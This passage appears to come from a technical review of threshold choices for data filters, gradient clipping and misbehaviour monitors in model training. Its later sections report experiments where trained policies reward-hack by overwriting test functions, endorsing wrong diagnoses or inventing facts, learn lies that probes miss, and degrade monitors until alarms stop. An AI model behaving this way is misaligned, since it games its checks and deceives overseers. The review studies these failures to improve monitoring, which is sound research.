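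FlexMatch's cutoffs never exceed FixMatch's fixed cutoff of 0.95, so on the same predictions FlexMatch keeps at least as many images. It may have outperformed FixMatch only because it keeps more. If so, a lower fixed cutoff should do as well as FlexMatch. *FreeMatch* (2022) tests this on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The cutoff set for FlexMatch in that test is the highest that any class can have.

| Setting | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
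|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.76% | 18.84% |
| 0.5 | 16.29% | 14.16% |
| 0.75 | 15.61% | 6.08% |

The three lower fixed cutoffs all did worse than the 7.47% that Zhang and colleagues measured at 0.95, although that figure comes from a different study. The gain seems to come from keeping more examples from the classes that lag behind, since keeping more from every class did not help. The adaptive rule also depends on an absolute constant, and at 0.25 it was the worse of the two.

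FreeMatch replaces this constant with a running average of the classifier's confidence, scaled for each class, so the cutoff starts low and rises as the classifier improves. *FreeMatch* argues that with only ten labels, cutoffs derived from a high fixed value can exclude so many unlabelled images that the classifier overfits the few labelled ones.

The evidence for percentile cutoffs is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared their percentile method with FixMatch on MS-COCO, a set of photographs that can each contain several of 80 types of object. Their method marks an object as present in the highest-scoring 2% of images, its usual cutoff, and as absent in the lowest-scoring 10%. With a tenth of the training images labelled, mean average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks images for each object, was 35.26% with FixMatch and 37.64% with their method. AUROC was almost the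 same, at 89.71% and 89.82%. With 2% labelled, their method's mean average precision was half a point higher than FixMatch's, but its AUROC was more than one point lower.

The fixed baseline marked an object as present if its score was above 0.95 and as absent if its score was below 0. No score is below 0, so the baseline had no "absent" labels to learn from. The percentile rule may have done better only because it used more data. A fixed lower cutoff such as 0.05 would have tested this.

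These methods are several years old, and more recent work tends to avoid a single cutoff. Chen and colleagues already gave each image a weight instead of using a cutoff. Images with above-average confidence count in full, and the weight of the others falls along a bell curve, to 0.61 at one standard deviation below the running average and 0.14 at two.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, also change what the filter measures. Suppose two images each have a top class at 70%, with three other classes. For one image the remaining 30% is spread evenly, and for the other it is split 28%, 1% and 1%, so there is a serious rival. A confidence cutoff can't tell them apart. CoVar adds the variance of the remaining probabilities, $v$, to the score. With $K$ classes and a top probability $p$, the main part of the score is

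$$-\log p + \frac{(K-1)^2}{2(1-p)}\,v,$$

and lower is better. The evenly spread image scores 0.36 and the one with a rival scores 0.60, as bad as an evenly spread image with a top probability of only 55%. The method then separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones without a hand-set cutoff and converts the result into weights. Liu and colleagues report clear gains on two image-segmentation datasets but only "competitive or improved" error rates on the standard classification sets. The gains also don't isolate the threshold, because the ranking changed too.

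*Feedback-Driven Pseudo-Label Reliability Assessment* (Ghamsarian, Nasirihaghighi and colleagues, 2025) found that in medical image segmentation, the best fixed cutoff becomes harder to predict as labelled data shrinks. Its method makes three copies of the model at each step, trains each with a different cutoff and tests them on a labelled batch. It then trains the real model with the best cutoff, and if the highest or lowest cutoff keeps performing best, it moves all three in that direction. This resembles a tracked threshold, except that it follows accuracy instead of a target share. It can therefore respond differently to harmless and harmful shifts in confidence, which a rule based on scores alone can't do. However, the model also trains on the labelled images, so the test may favour cutoffs that help it overfit them.

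### Filtering a corpus once

Developers usually filter a pretraining corpus before training starts. The documents and the classifier don't change, so each document's score stays the same. Any fixed cutoff therefore keeps a fixed percentage of the corpus, which makes it equivalent to a percentile cutoff.

Two well-known corpora from 2024 were filtered with different kinds of threshold. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face scored web pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 3. This absolute threshold kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or 9%. DataComp-LM, a benchmark for building training corpora, used a relative threshold, ranking pages with a different classifier and keeping the top 10%. The two filters were about equally strict, but comparing models trained on the two corpora would reveal little about thresholds, because the classifiers and the underlying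 pages also differ.

The rules give different results when a developer applies them to new data. For example, suppose two sources have a million pages each, with 30% good pages in one and 2% in the other, and the fixed cutoff keeps 80% of good pages and 3% of poor ones.

| | Source with 30% good pages | Source with 2% good pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed cutoff:** pages kept | 261,000 | 45,400 |
| Share of kept pages that are good | 92% | 35% |
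| **Top 10% of each source:** pages kept | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of kept pages that are good, at most | 100% | 20% |
| Share of good pages kept, at most | 33% | 100% |

Taking the top 10% of each source separately discards at least two thirds of the good pages in the better source and keeps junk to fill the quota from the poorer one. Pooling the sources before taking the percentile avoids this, because the same cutoff then applies to every page. A static corpus doesn't drift, but the developer still has to guess how much of it is worth keeping. That guess is easy to revise, because the developer can train small models on several versions of the corpus and compare them, as DataComp-LM did, and earlier filtering decisions haven't changed the documents.

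### When the model in training does the scoring

In online batch selection, the model scores the data as it learns. At each step it computes the loss on a large batch of candidates and trains on only some of them, often those with the highest loss. The selection rule is nearly always relative, partly because hardware works best with batches of constant size.

A fixed cutoff on the loss would also be hard to set, because losses fall during training. If losses follow an exponential distribution, a cutoff of 1.0 selects 65% of the data when the average loss is 2.3, 14% when it is 0.5 and 0.7% when it is 0.2. But a relative rule keeps selecting the hardest tenth after the model has learned everything learnable, and by then many of the hardest examples have wrong labels. Reducible holdout loss selection addresses this by subtracting the loss of another model trained on separate data, since an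 example that is hard for both models is probably noise. This improves the ranking, but the rule still selects a fixed share of the examples.

Small-loss selection reverses the rule by keeping the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of each batch with the lowest losses, where $\epsilon$ is the developer's estimate of the fraction of labels that are wrong. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. In Co-teaching (2018), two networks train side by side and each selects examples for the other, so that a network is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching gradually raises the fraction dropped to $\epsilon$ over the first epochs, because initial losses reveal little about which labels are wrong.

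The result then depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose the developer sets it to 20% and the ranking is perfect. If 40% of labels are wrong, a quarter of the surviving data still has wrong labels. If only 5% are wrong, three quarters of the discarded data has correct labels. A fixed loss cutoff doesn't need $\epsilon$, but as the network memorizes the wrong labels, their losses drop below the cutoff and the filter stops removing them, even though the data hasn't changed. Memorization eventually ruins the ranking too, and a relative rule then discards correct and incorrect labels alike.

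### Cutoffs on gradient size

Some filters act on the update to the model's weights instead of the data. The optimizer computes this update from the batch's gradient, and the norm measures the gradient's size. A gradient with an unusually large norm can cause a spike in the loss from which training may never recover. The standard protection is to scale down any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed cutoff, typically 1.0, so that its norm equals the cutoff.

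Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, point out that norms usually shrink during training. If the average has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, a gradient of 0.9 is highly unusual but still passes a cutoff of 1.0. Their method applies an exponentially weighted baseline to the norms, with running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the z-score $z$ of a new norm is above 2.5, the method reduces the norm to

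$$\mu + \frac{2.5^2}{z}\,\sigma.$$

With a mean of 0.2 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.05, the gradient norm of 0.9 has a z-score of 14 and is reduced to 0.22. The method then updates its running statistics with the reduced norm instead of the original, which limits how much a spike distorts them. Leaving spikes out altogether would bias the statistics downwards and make the method clip more and more.

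Kumar and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens with each rule. AutoClip sets its cutoff at a percentile of all past norms.

| Rule | Loss spikes | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 |
| Fixed cutoff of 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Percentile of past norms (AutoClip) | 0 | 2.20 |
| Running z-score (ZClip) | 0 | 2.18 |

Both relative rules clearly outperformed the fixed one and performed similarly to each other. The comparison was uneven because Kumar and colleagues tried six z-score thresholds, from 1.5 to 4, but only one fixed cutoff, 1.0, which their own argument implies was too high for most of the run. The learning rate in this test also favoured the relative rules. When each method used its best learning rate, the training losses were 2.27 for the fixed cutoff and 2.14 for ZClip. At the lowest rate both reached 2.46, and at the highest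 both diverged because the norms stayed high and both rules clipped continuously.

*CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with a model of 19 billion parameters and 84 billion tokens. The method treats each weight matrix separately. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and the method shrinks mainly the large ones, so a spike in one direction doesn't weaken the others. The threshold for each matrix is 1.3 times a running average of the largest singular value left after earlier clipping.

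| Rule | Validation loss | Relative spikes | Steps with norm above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff on the whole gradient | 1.8962 | 38 | 10 |
| ZClip | 1.8937 | 75 | 52 |
| History of norms for each tensor (AdaGC) | 1.8872 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed cutoff on singular values | 1.8864 | 22 | 1 |
| CAST | 1.8738 | 1 | 0 |

Here ZClip hardly improved on the fixed cutoff and had twice as many spikes. These counts aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Kumar and colleagues counted spikes in the loss, while Li and colleagues counted gradients that were more than twice the recent median before clipping. A rule that neutralizes every spike could therefore still have a high count in Li and colleagues' results. The losses are easier to interpret, and they were lower with a fixed cutoff on singular values than with ZClip's adaptive cutoff on the overall norm, so what the filter measured mattered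 at least as much as whether the threshold moved. However, there was only one run per method, and several of these gaps are small enough to be chance.

To test the effect of the adaptive threshold, Li and colleagues replaced CAST's running average with a fixed value of 0.1 and left the rest of the method unchanged. The validation loss rose to 1.9215, worse than with any ordinary fixed cutoff in the study. But CAST first rescales each gradient so that a typical entry is about 1. A square matrix of independent entries of that size, as wide as this model's hidden layers, would have a largest singular value of nearly 80. A threshold of 0.1 therefore clips practically everything, and clipping was active for every eligible matrix at the end of the run. The ablation shows that a badly chosen fixed threshold is harmful, but it does not show that thresholds should adapt.

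CAST's own threshold also triggers clipping often. If clipping is active and the largest singular value before clipping stays constant at $\sigma$, the threshold settles at $0.83\sigma$ and the output at $0.64\sigma$. The rule therefore keeps clipping even though nothing unusual is happening. In the last 200 steps of the real run, clipping was active for 88% of eligible matrices on average.

That would ruin a filter that discards data, but gradient clipping only shrinks updates. A false positive loses part of one step, and the model still learns something from the batch. Some developers do discard batches after a spike. Kumar and colleagues describe a run with a 540-billion-parameter model in which the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint more than 20 times and skipped several hundred batches each time. Replaying the same batches didn't reliably reproduce the spike, so most of the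 skipped data was probably harmless. Screening rollouts is more like skipping batches than like clipping. False positives do more harm in screening than in clipping, so the success of relative clipping rules is weak evidence for relative screening rules.

### Lie detectors and expensive labels

Developers can also use a monitor to choose which data to review more closely. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies this in a setting called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Developers often train chat models on human choices between pairs of responses, and people may prefer a pleasant lie if they don't notice it's false. In SOLiD, a probe scores each response. Cheap labellers judge the responses that pass, and expensive labellers who can recognize lies judge the flagged ones.

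The experiments simulate the labellers with rewards of 2 for a lie that passes, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that the probe flags. The chance that a response with reward $R_1$ wins against one with reward $R_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

A lie is chosen over the truth 73% of the time when the probe misses it and 12% of the time when the probe flags it. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well on the reward model. The probe is used only in labeling, unlike the probes that other researchers apply during reinforcement learning.

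The developer sets a fixed threshold that reaches a target recall on the bad calibration examples. The false-positive rate is whatever results from that threshold. Cundy and Gleave calibrated theirs on about 300 examples and couldn't set a recall below 50–60%. At that point the probe already flagged none of the truthful examples, and telling stricter thresholds apart would have taken thousands of examples.

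Recall determined whether training produced an honest model. Based on the win rates above, the labels favour the truth on average when recall is above about 38%. Yet with GRPO, more than 85% of responses were deceptive once recall fell below about 75%, because GRPO lets the policy explore and find the kinds of lies that go undetected. Direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of responses without exploration, kept deception below 25% at realistic recall levels. Keeping the policy close to its starting point also reduced deception.

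*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters, with recall targets from 60% to 99%. At 99% recall, the share of responses that were deceptive and that the probe missed fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only at recall of 80% or more. The figure for the largest model is only approximate, because the language model that judged deception disagreed with a human on 14% of a 50-response sample.

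The false-positive rate depended heavily on whether the probe had trained on similar data.

| Probe's training data | Responses to label | Model | Recall target | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Written in advance | Larger than 1B | 90% | below 3% |
| A different dataset of lies | Written in advance | Qwen | 90% | above 30% |
| Responses written in advance | The model's own | Llama 8B | high targets | above 50% |

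With the different dataset of lies, deception stayed close to its usual level at high recall. False positives in SOLiD raise the cost of labelling but don't corrupt the labels, because the expensive labellers recognize a truthful response when they get one. The dataset understates this added cost because half of its responses are lies. At 90% recall, the probe flags about 47% of responses with a 3% false-positive rate and 60% with a 30% rate. If lies made up 2% of the data, those shares would be about 5% and 31%, and at the 30% rate only one flagged response in 17 would be a lie.

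A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, omits the expensive labellers and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, so false positives now distort the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues nevertheless found that it worked about as well as the original, with 10–20% undetected deception at recall of 90% or more, and that it still worked when the false-positive rate reached roughly 50%.

The design of the dataset may explain this, because every comparison is between a truthful response and a lie. If errors on the two responses are independent, then with 99% recall and a 50% false-positive rate, the truthful response still wins about 68% of comparisons, down from 87% with expensive labellers. The lie is usually flagged too, so wrongly flagging the truthful response mostly just makes a likely win uncertain. In ordinary preference data, most pairs would contain two honest responses. A false positive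 would then make the better response lose to a worse one, and these experiments don't measure that harm.

Cundy and Gleave also examined how evasion affects the probe's scores. One policy, trained with a probe whose recall was 57%, lied in 93% of its responses. Nearly all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also produced more false positives. A rule that flagged the top 5% of this policy's responses would have missed at least 94% of the lies.

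## Experiments on screening rollouts for misbehaviour

In the SOLiD experiments, the probe only decided who labelled a response. Wong and colleagues ran their monitors during reinforcement learning itself, so each flag affected the policy that wrote the next batch. They trained Qwen3-4B, without visible reasoning, in three environments with loopholes:

| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
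|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the test function so that a wrong solution passes |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorsing the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | Accuracy, writing quality and detail, with detail counting double | Inventing facts to raise the detail score |

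No prompt told the model to exploit these loopholes. Each setting used ten seeds, and runs lasted 400 steps (200 for biographies). A coding run counted as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if correctness fell below half its starting rate. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems counted as hacked.

The main probe read the policy's own activations, and the main judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10. Both had fixed thresholds.

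A preliminary 2025 version of the study had more encouraging results. It used three seeds, 200 steps and a probe trained on answers from models that had already learned the hack. Penalties from that probe prevented hacking in every run, and screening with perfect labels kept it below 1%. In the full study, the main probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. The model hacked in most runs with a probe penalty and in four of the ten runs screened with perfect labels.

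### What the thresholds flagged in practice

Wong and colleagues chose the coding probe's three thresholds using held-out deception data. The table compares their target false-positive rates with the error rates on coding answers.

| Threshold | Target false-positive rate | Actual rate on coding answers | Recall | Flags in a clean batch of 256: intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 3 | 2 |
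| 0.48 | 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 13 | 25 |
| 0.29 | 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 26 | 102 |

A uniform shift in scores can't explain these errors, because the strictest threshold flagged slightly too little while the loosest flagged four times too much. The scores were distributed differently on the new task, with 30% of the good coding answers scoring between 0.29 and 0.48, compared with about 5% of the good calibration examples.

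A batch quantile avoids this problem at the start of training, as does a fixed threshold set on the run's own early rollouts. Wong and colleagues mention using the false-positive rates from the first 15 to 20 steps. In the coding environment, where the model doesn't hack at first, 15 steps supply 3,840 good rollouts, but for only 240 prompts. In medical chat, not all the early rollouts are good, because the model endorsed some wrong diagnoses even before training.

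The medical probe was also very sensitive to its threshold. At 0.98 it flagged 10.4% of good answers and caught 18% of hacks, and at 0.93 it flagged 48.1% and caught 75%. If every score had drifted up by 0.05, a filter set at 0.98 would therefore have discarded nearly half the good answers instead of about a tenth.

Judges that gave whole-number scores had fewer thresholds to choose from. In coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash couldn't get its false-positive rate below 11.1%, and Kimi K2.5 reached 4.7% only at a threshold near the bottom of its scale. Qwen3 235B did worse on biographies, in a test with just 93 examples. Its strictest threshold flagged 25% of good biographies and only 29% of hacked ones, barely better than chance. A 5% quantile rule could have met its target by flagging about one in five of the top-scoring biographies at random, but recall would have fallen to around 6%.

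Error rates measured before training also failed to predict those during training. The biography probe detected 68% of hacks in the calibration set but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to hack. In three runs that used Qwen3 235B as the judge for the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, so a second judge may not be an independent check. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had nearly identical recall and false-positive rates before training, yet the policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

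Recall also varies with the policy that produces the hacks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow a written constitution and then rewarded them for hacking coding tasks. Monitors caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of those from a model without the constitution training.

### How accurate a penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards of hacking and honest work to explain when a penalty should deter hacking. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and each flag subtracts 3 points, a hack earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ on average. When hacking typically starts, the policy solves about 35% of problems honestly. With a 10% false-positive rate, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$ on average, which is more than a hack.

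The same calculation works for any monitor. Let $r$ be its recall, $g$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the 3-point reward. Honest work pays better on average if

$$w\,(r - \text{FPR}) > 1 - g.$$

With the standard penalty ($w = 1$) and a 35% success rate, recall has to exceed the false-positive rate by at least 65 percentage points.

| Monitor for coding answers | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference, in points |
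|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 12 |
| Probe, threshold 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |
| Probe, threshold 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 64 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 82 |

By this estimate, the standard probe penalty would not have reliably deterred hacking at any threshold, and the main judge fell just short of the requirement even before its accuracy dropped. Doubling the penalty halves the required difference. Easier problems also help, because a higher $g$ makes honest work more attractive. In the experiments, when the model started with easier problems, hacking was less common in both monitored and unmonitored runs, and only 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked.

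The estimate is rough because GRPO compares rollouts within a group and the error rates change as the policy learns. It also doesn't distinguish predictable errors from random ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping labels at random, so the policy could not learn a pattern in the errors. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy is well below the estimated requirement because its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by only 40 points. This monitor still suppressed hacking at least as well as the real probe and judge, even though their accuracy before training was the same or higher.

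This condition is especially hard to meet with a batch quantile. The flagged share limits recall, so even with a perfect ranking, a 5% rule falls below the required 65 points once hacks exceed about 8% of the batch. When half the rollouts are hacks, the rule would have to flag about a third of the batch for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. A 5% rule that deters a hack while it is rare can therefore stop deterring it as it spreads, which is when the penalty matters most.

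### Screening compared with penalties

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues varied the penalty size, the threshold and how the monitor's output affected training. Some runs gave flagged rollouts a fixed penalty, some made the penalty proportional to the score, and others screened out flagged rollouts. Small penalties and strict thresholds failed to stop hacking. Larger penalties and looser thresholds stopped more of it, but they also changed how the probe scored the policy's outputs.

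To measure this change, the researchers passed the same text through the original and the trained model and compared the probe's scores. After training with the standard probe penalty, scores had fallen by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would take an answer from 0.60 to 0.36, below the 0.48 threshold. But hacking was already common before the scores fell. At first the policy had produced more of the hacks that the probe missed even on the original model's activations. A threshold that moved down with the scores would therefore have responded to the later drop but done little about the earlier hacks.

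Screening with a probe caused no measurable drift of this kind. Scores fell in the toy model of repeated filtering, but there the policy learned only by imitating the samples that passed the filter, whereas here it learned from the reward. Screened runs could still learn from hacks that the probe missed. Screening with judges had no benefit over penalties.

The researchers also calculated the ratio of penalties to other rewards in the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio were less likely to end in hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. The model hardly hacks in those steps, so nearly all the penalties come from false positives. This doesn't mean that false positives prevent hacking, because a looser threshold raises recall as well as the false-positive rate, and a larger penalty makes both correct and incorrect flags count for more.

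Too many false positives can also stop a policy from learning. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning that the policy stopped solving problems. In the example run the researchers examined, nearly all flagged rollouts were false positives. With the standard penalty of 3, a genuine but failed attempt earns −2.5 if the monitor flags it, while an unflagged answer that solves nothing earns 0.5 as long as it compiles. So when the monitor flags most of a group, training can favour useless answers. Ten of the study's 670 runs collapsed in this way to avoid a monitor, all in the coding environment.

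### Why perfect labels failed in four of ten runs

Screening with perfect labels removed every reward hack from training, yet hacking still took over in four of ten coding runs. This happened because a rollout counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Rollouts that overwrote the tests but solved the problem passed the filter and kept their reward.

A hypothetical group of four rollouts illustrates the effect. One overwrites the tests and is wrong, one overwrites them and is correct, one is correct without touching them, and one fails.

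| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, screening | Advantage, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites tests, wrong | 3 | none | −1.00 |
| Overwrites tests, correct | 3 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Honest, correct | 3 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | −1.41 | −1.00 |

Under screening, overwriting the tests is rewarded in this group and never penalized. Under a penalty, the wrong rollout discourages overwriting about as strongly as the correct one encourages it. In the failed runs, overwriting became common among correct solutions, and the policy could then hack simply by getting the solution wrong while still overwriting the tests.

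Some apparent false positives may therefore be worth removing. A monitor that flags every rollout that overwrites the tests would have a higher false-positive rate, by the study's definition, than one that flags only complete hacks, but it would probably be the better filter. A batch quantile that drops more rollouts than there are hacks could also help by accident. If the monitor gives the next-highest scores to other rollouts that overwrite the tests, the quantile removes rollouts that reinforce the same habit. If honest but unusual solutions score next highest, it removes those instead.

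Wong and colleagues respond by combining screening with a loose threshold, so that the filter also removes many of these incomplete hacks.

### The case for a loose threshold

For medical chat and biographies, the researchers combined the changes that had helped in coding. They loosened the thresholds, used easier problems and a more capable judge, and screened rollouts instead of penalizing them when the monitor was a probe. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training.

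| Environment and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

The medical probe is the best evidence that screening can tolerate false positives. Its threshold flagged 48% of good answers on calibration data, but performance was only 1.2 points lower than in unmonitored runs. With sixteen answers per prompt, about eight remain after that much screening, which is still enough to compare. The improved design also used easier problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives. To match this threshold, a batch-quantile rule would have to drop at least the top half of each batch, because the threshold flagged 75% of hacks as well as 48% of good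 answers.

The biography judge suppressed hacking, but with a clearer loss of performance. Its policy's accuracy score rose from 0.23 before training to 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the researchers trained without the loophole. No intervention in the study eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

A loose threshold is riskier with a penalty than with screening. In one coding run with a loose probe penalty, the monitor flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, and every flag was false because the policy never hacked. By step 400, it flagged almost none. The false-positive rate had improved, but the probe's recall on a held-out set of known hacks had dropped from 89% to 48%.

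Without that test, nothing in the run's outputs would have revealed the problem. The training had weakened the monitor by penalizing good answers, and the monitor would have been much less able to catch a policy that later discovered the hack. The researchers measured recall only at the fixed threshold, so it isn't clear how many of the missed hacks a lower threshold would catch.

Under the fixed threshold, the pressure on scores faded as the flags disappeared, and the researchers expected no further drift. A batch-quantile rule would keep penalizing the highest-scoring answers in every batch, so scores would probably continue to fall. Dropping those answers instead of penalizing them would create less pressure, judging by the lack of drift in screened runs.

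### When the alarms stop but the ranking survives

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the clearest case of a threshold failing while the scores remained informative. Its monitor uses representational effective theory, a method that compresses a model's internal activations into a short vector and learns to predict how the vector changes from one token to the next. One coordinate of this vector gives each token a hacking score.

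The researchers trained the monitor on synthetic coding transcripts that they ran through GPT-OSS-20B before that model had learned to hack. They then tested it on 553 answers from a later version of the model that hacked often. The monitor flagged an answer if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacks and 14 of the 275 other answers, a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers had looked at some of the later model's outputs when choosing the threshold, so the test wasn't entirely blind.

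They also used monitors in two kinds of training run, each 720 steps long. In **reward shaping**, tokens that the monitor scored highly lost reward, and answers it flagged lost their reward for passing the tests. With a **direct penalty**, the monitor's scores were part of the training loss, so the optimizer could calculate how to change the model to lower them.

After the researchers trained the models with a direct penalty, they ran the same 553 answers through the updated models. At the original threshold, no answer triggered an alarm in any of the 12 runs (four monitors with three seeds each), so recall and the false-positive rate were both zero. But for the main monitor, the AUROC on individual tokens was still 0.992 to 0.993, close to the 0.995 in the original test. Hacking had also returned in all three of that monitor's runs.

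A batch-quantile rule could recover some of these hacks. For example, a rule that ranked the 553 answers by their 20th-highest token score and flagged the top 5% would flag 28. Even if all 28 were hacks, recall would be only 10%, and 250 hacks would go unflagged. The table extends the calculation to batches of 1,000 answers with other base rates, assuming a perfect ranking.

| Hacks in 1,000 answers | Old threshold: hacks caught | Top 5%: hacks caught | Good answers dropped | Top 50%: hacks caught | Good answers dropped |
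|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50 | – | 500 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 490 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| 500 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A flagged share large enough to catch every hack in the last row costs about half the good answers when hacks are rare.

Assuming a perfect ranking is optimistic, because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks tokens, not whole answers. An answer triggers an alarm if 20 of its tokens exceed the threshold. The test set has about 1,500 non-hacking tokens per answer, so 1.3% of them are enough to flag a clean answer. A hacked answer has about 270 hacking tokens. A lower threshold could therefore catch most hacks, unless the high-scoring tokens in clean answers cluster in the same few places. The test also reused old answers, and the updated policies' own hacks might rank differently.

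In principle, the developer could do better by recalibrating the fixed threshold. The developer would keep a set of answers known to be good, run them through the current policy from time to time, and move the threshold to the 95th percentile of their scores. The rule would then flag about 5% of good answers, provided that the stored answers still resembled the policy's good ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu recommend testing recalibration but haven't tested it themselves.

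Hacking stayed near zero in some runs that used a direct penalty and a different version of the monitor, even after the monitor stopped raising alarms. With 64 rollouts per step, a 5% quantile rule would have dropped about 2,300 rollouts over such a run, nearly all of them good.

With reward shaping, the original threshold kept working. After 720 steps, the main monitor still flagged nearly all the known hacks with few false alarms, and hacking stayed near zero in all three runs. A simpler linear probe suppressed hacking about as well. Reward shaping failed with a third monitor, which scored tokens along the average difference between hacking and other activations. It also flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped the run at step 90, after the reward had fallen to zero. They had set its threshold to match the main monitor's token false-positive rate on clean synthetic text, but calibration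 again failed to carry over to training. A cap on the flagged share could have limited the damage.

These results are more favourable to fixed thresholds than those of Wong and colleagues, who found large drifts in probe scores even though the policy received only rewards. A more accurate monitor may explain part of the difference, since it gives the policy fewer false positives to learn from. Accuracy can't explain all of it, because one of Wong and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.98 and still drifted. That probe was trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment. It suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32. The two studies also used different models and penalties, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu had only three seeds per setting.

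### The comparison that is missing

All of these runs kept their thresholds fixed. A search found no experiment that trains the same policy with fixed, batch-quantile and recalibrated thresholds. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation. Its probe detects a different behaviour, reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the correct answer. A flagged rollout gets no reward and no direct update, but it still counts as a zero in the group's mean. In the earlier example with one tampering rollout, this rule would give the honest solution an advantage of +1.73, as under a penalty, and the tampering rollout none, as under screening.

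Their training used a fixed threshold of 0.2 for competitive programming and 0.5 for other tasks. Afterwards, they simulated an adaptive threshold for the programming task, which starts at 0.2 and rises towards 0.5 as the model solves more problems. They applied it to saved checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Problems solved | Flagged by a fixed 0.5 | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 320 | 11% | 59% | 0.21 |
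| Step 440 | 18% | 13% | 0.28 |

The adaptive threshold would have flagged 21% of rollouts at step 440 and more than 59% at step 320, because it was stricter than 0.5 at the earlier step. It depends on the success rate, not the scores, so it can move in the opposite direction from a batch quantile. Between these checkpoints, high scores became rarer, which would usually lower a batch-quantile threshold, but the adaptive threshold rose. The simulation also omits feedback, because the saved models were not trained under the adaptive rule. Parekh and Goyal leave the training comparison to future work.

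Their experiment suggests a way to reduce drift without moving the threshold. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model, not from the policy, so the same text always gets the same score. On the programming task, the probe separated labelled examples perfectly before, during and after training. It flagged 7.6% of answers in the final evaluation, compared with 26.7% without the filter. An independent judge also found that the unwanted reasoning had become less common. The frozen copy adds one forward pass per rollout, and it can't prevent drift caused by the policy writing different text.

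Dropping the highest-scoring answers removes many of the successes that the policy needs to learn from, because on this task the unwanted reasoning was more common in successful answers. In the unfiltered model, the third of answers that scored highest for this reasoning were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the lowest third. After training, the filtered model solved 18.3% of the test problems and the unfiltered one solved 21.4%. With one run each and 131 test problems, that gap could be chance.

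When a probe does read the changing model, moving the threshold doesn't always restore its recall. Duan also measured how much static model updates reduced recall at a constant false-positive rate of 5%. The median loss was 9 percentage points for probes that detect harmful requests and 14 for those that detect personal information. Resetting the threshold to a 5% false-positive rate wouldn't recover these losses, because the probes' rankings had deteriorated.

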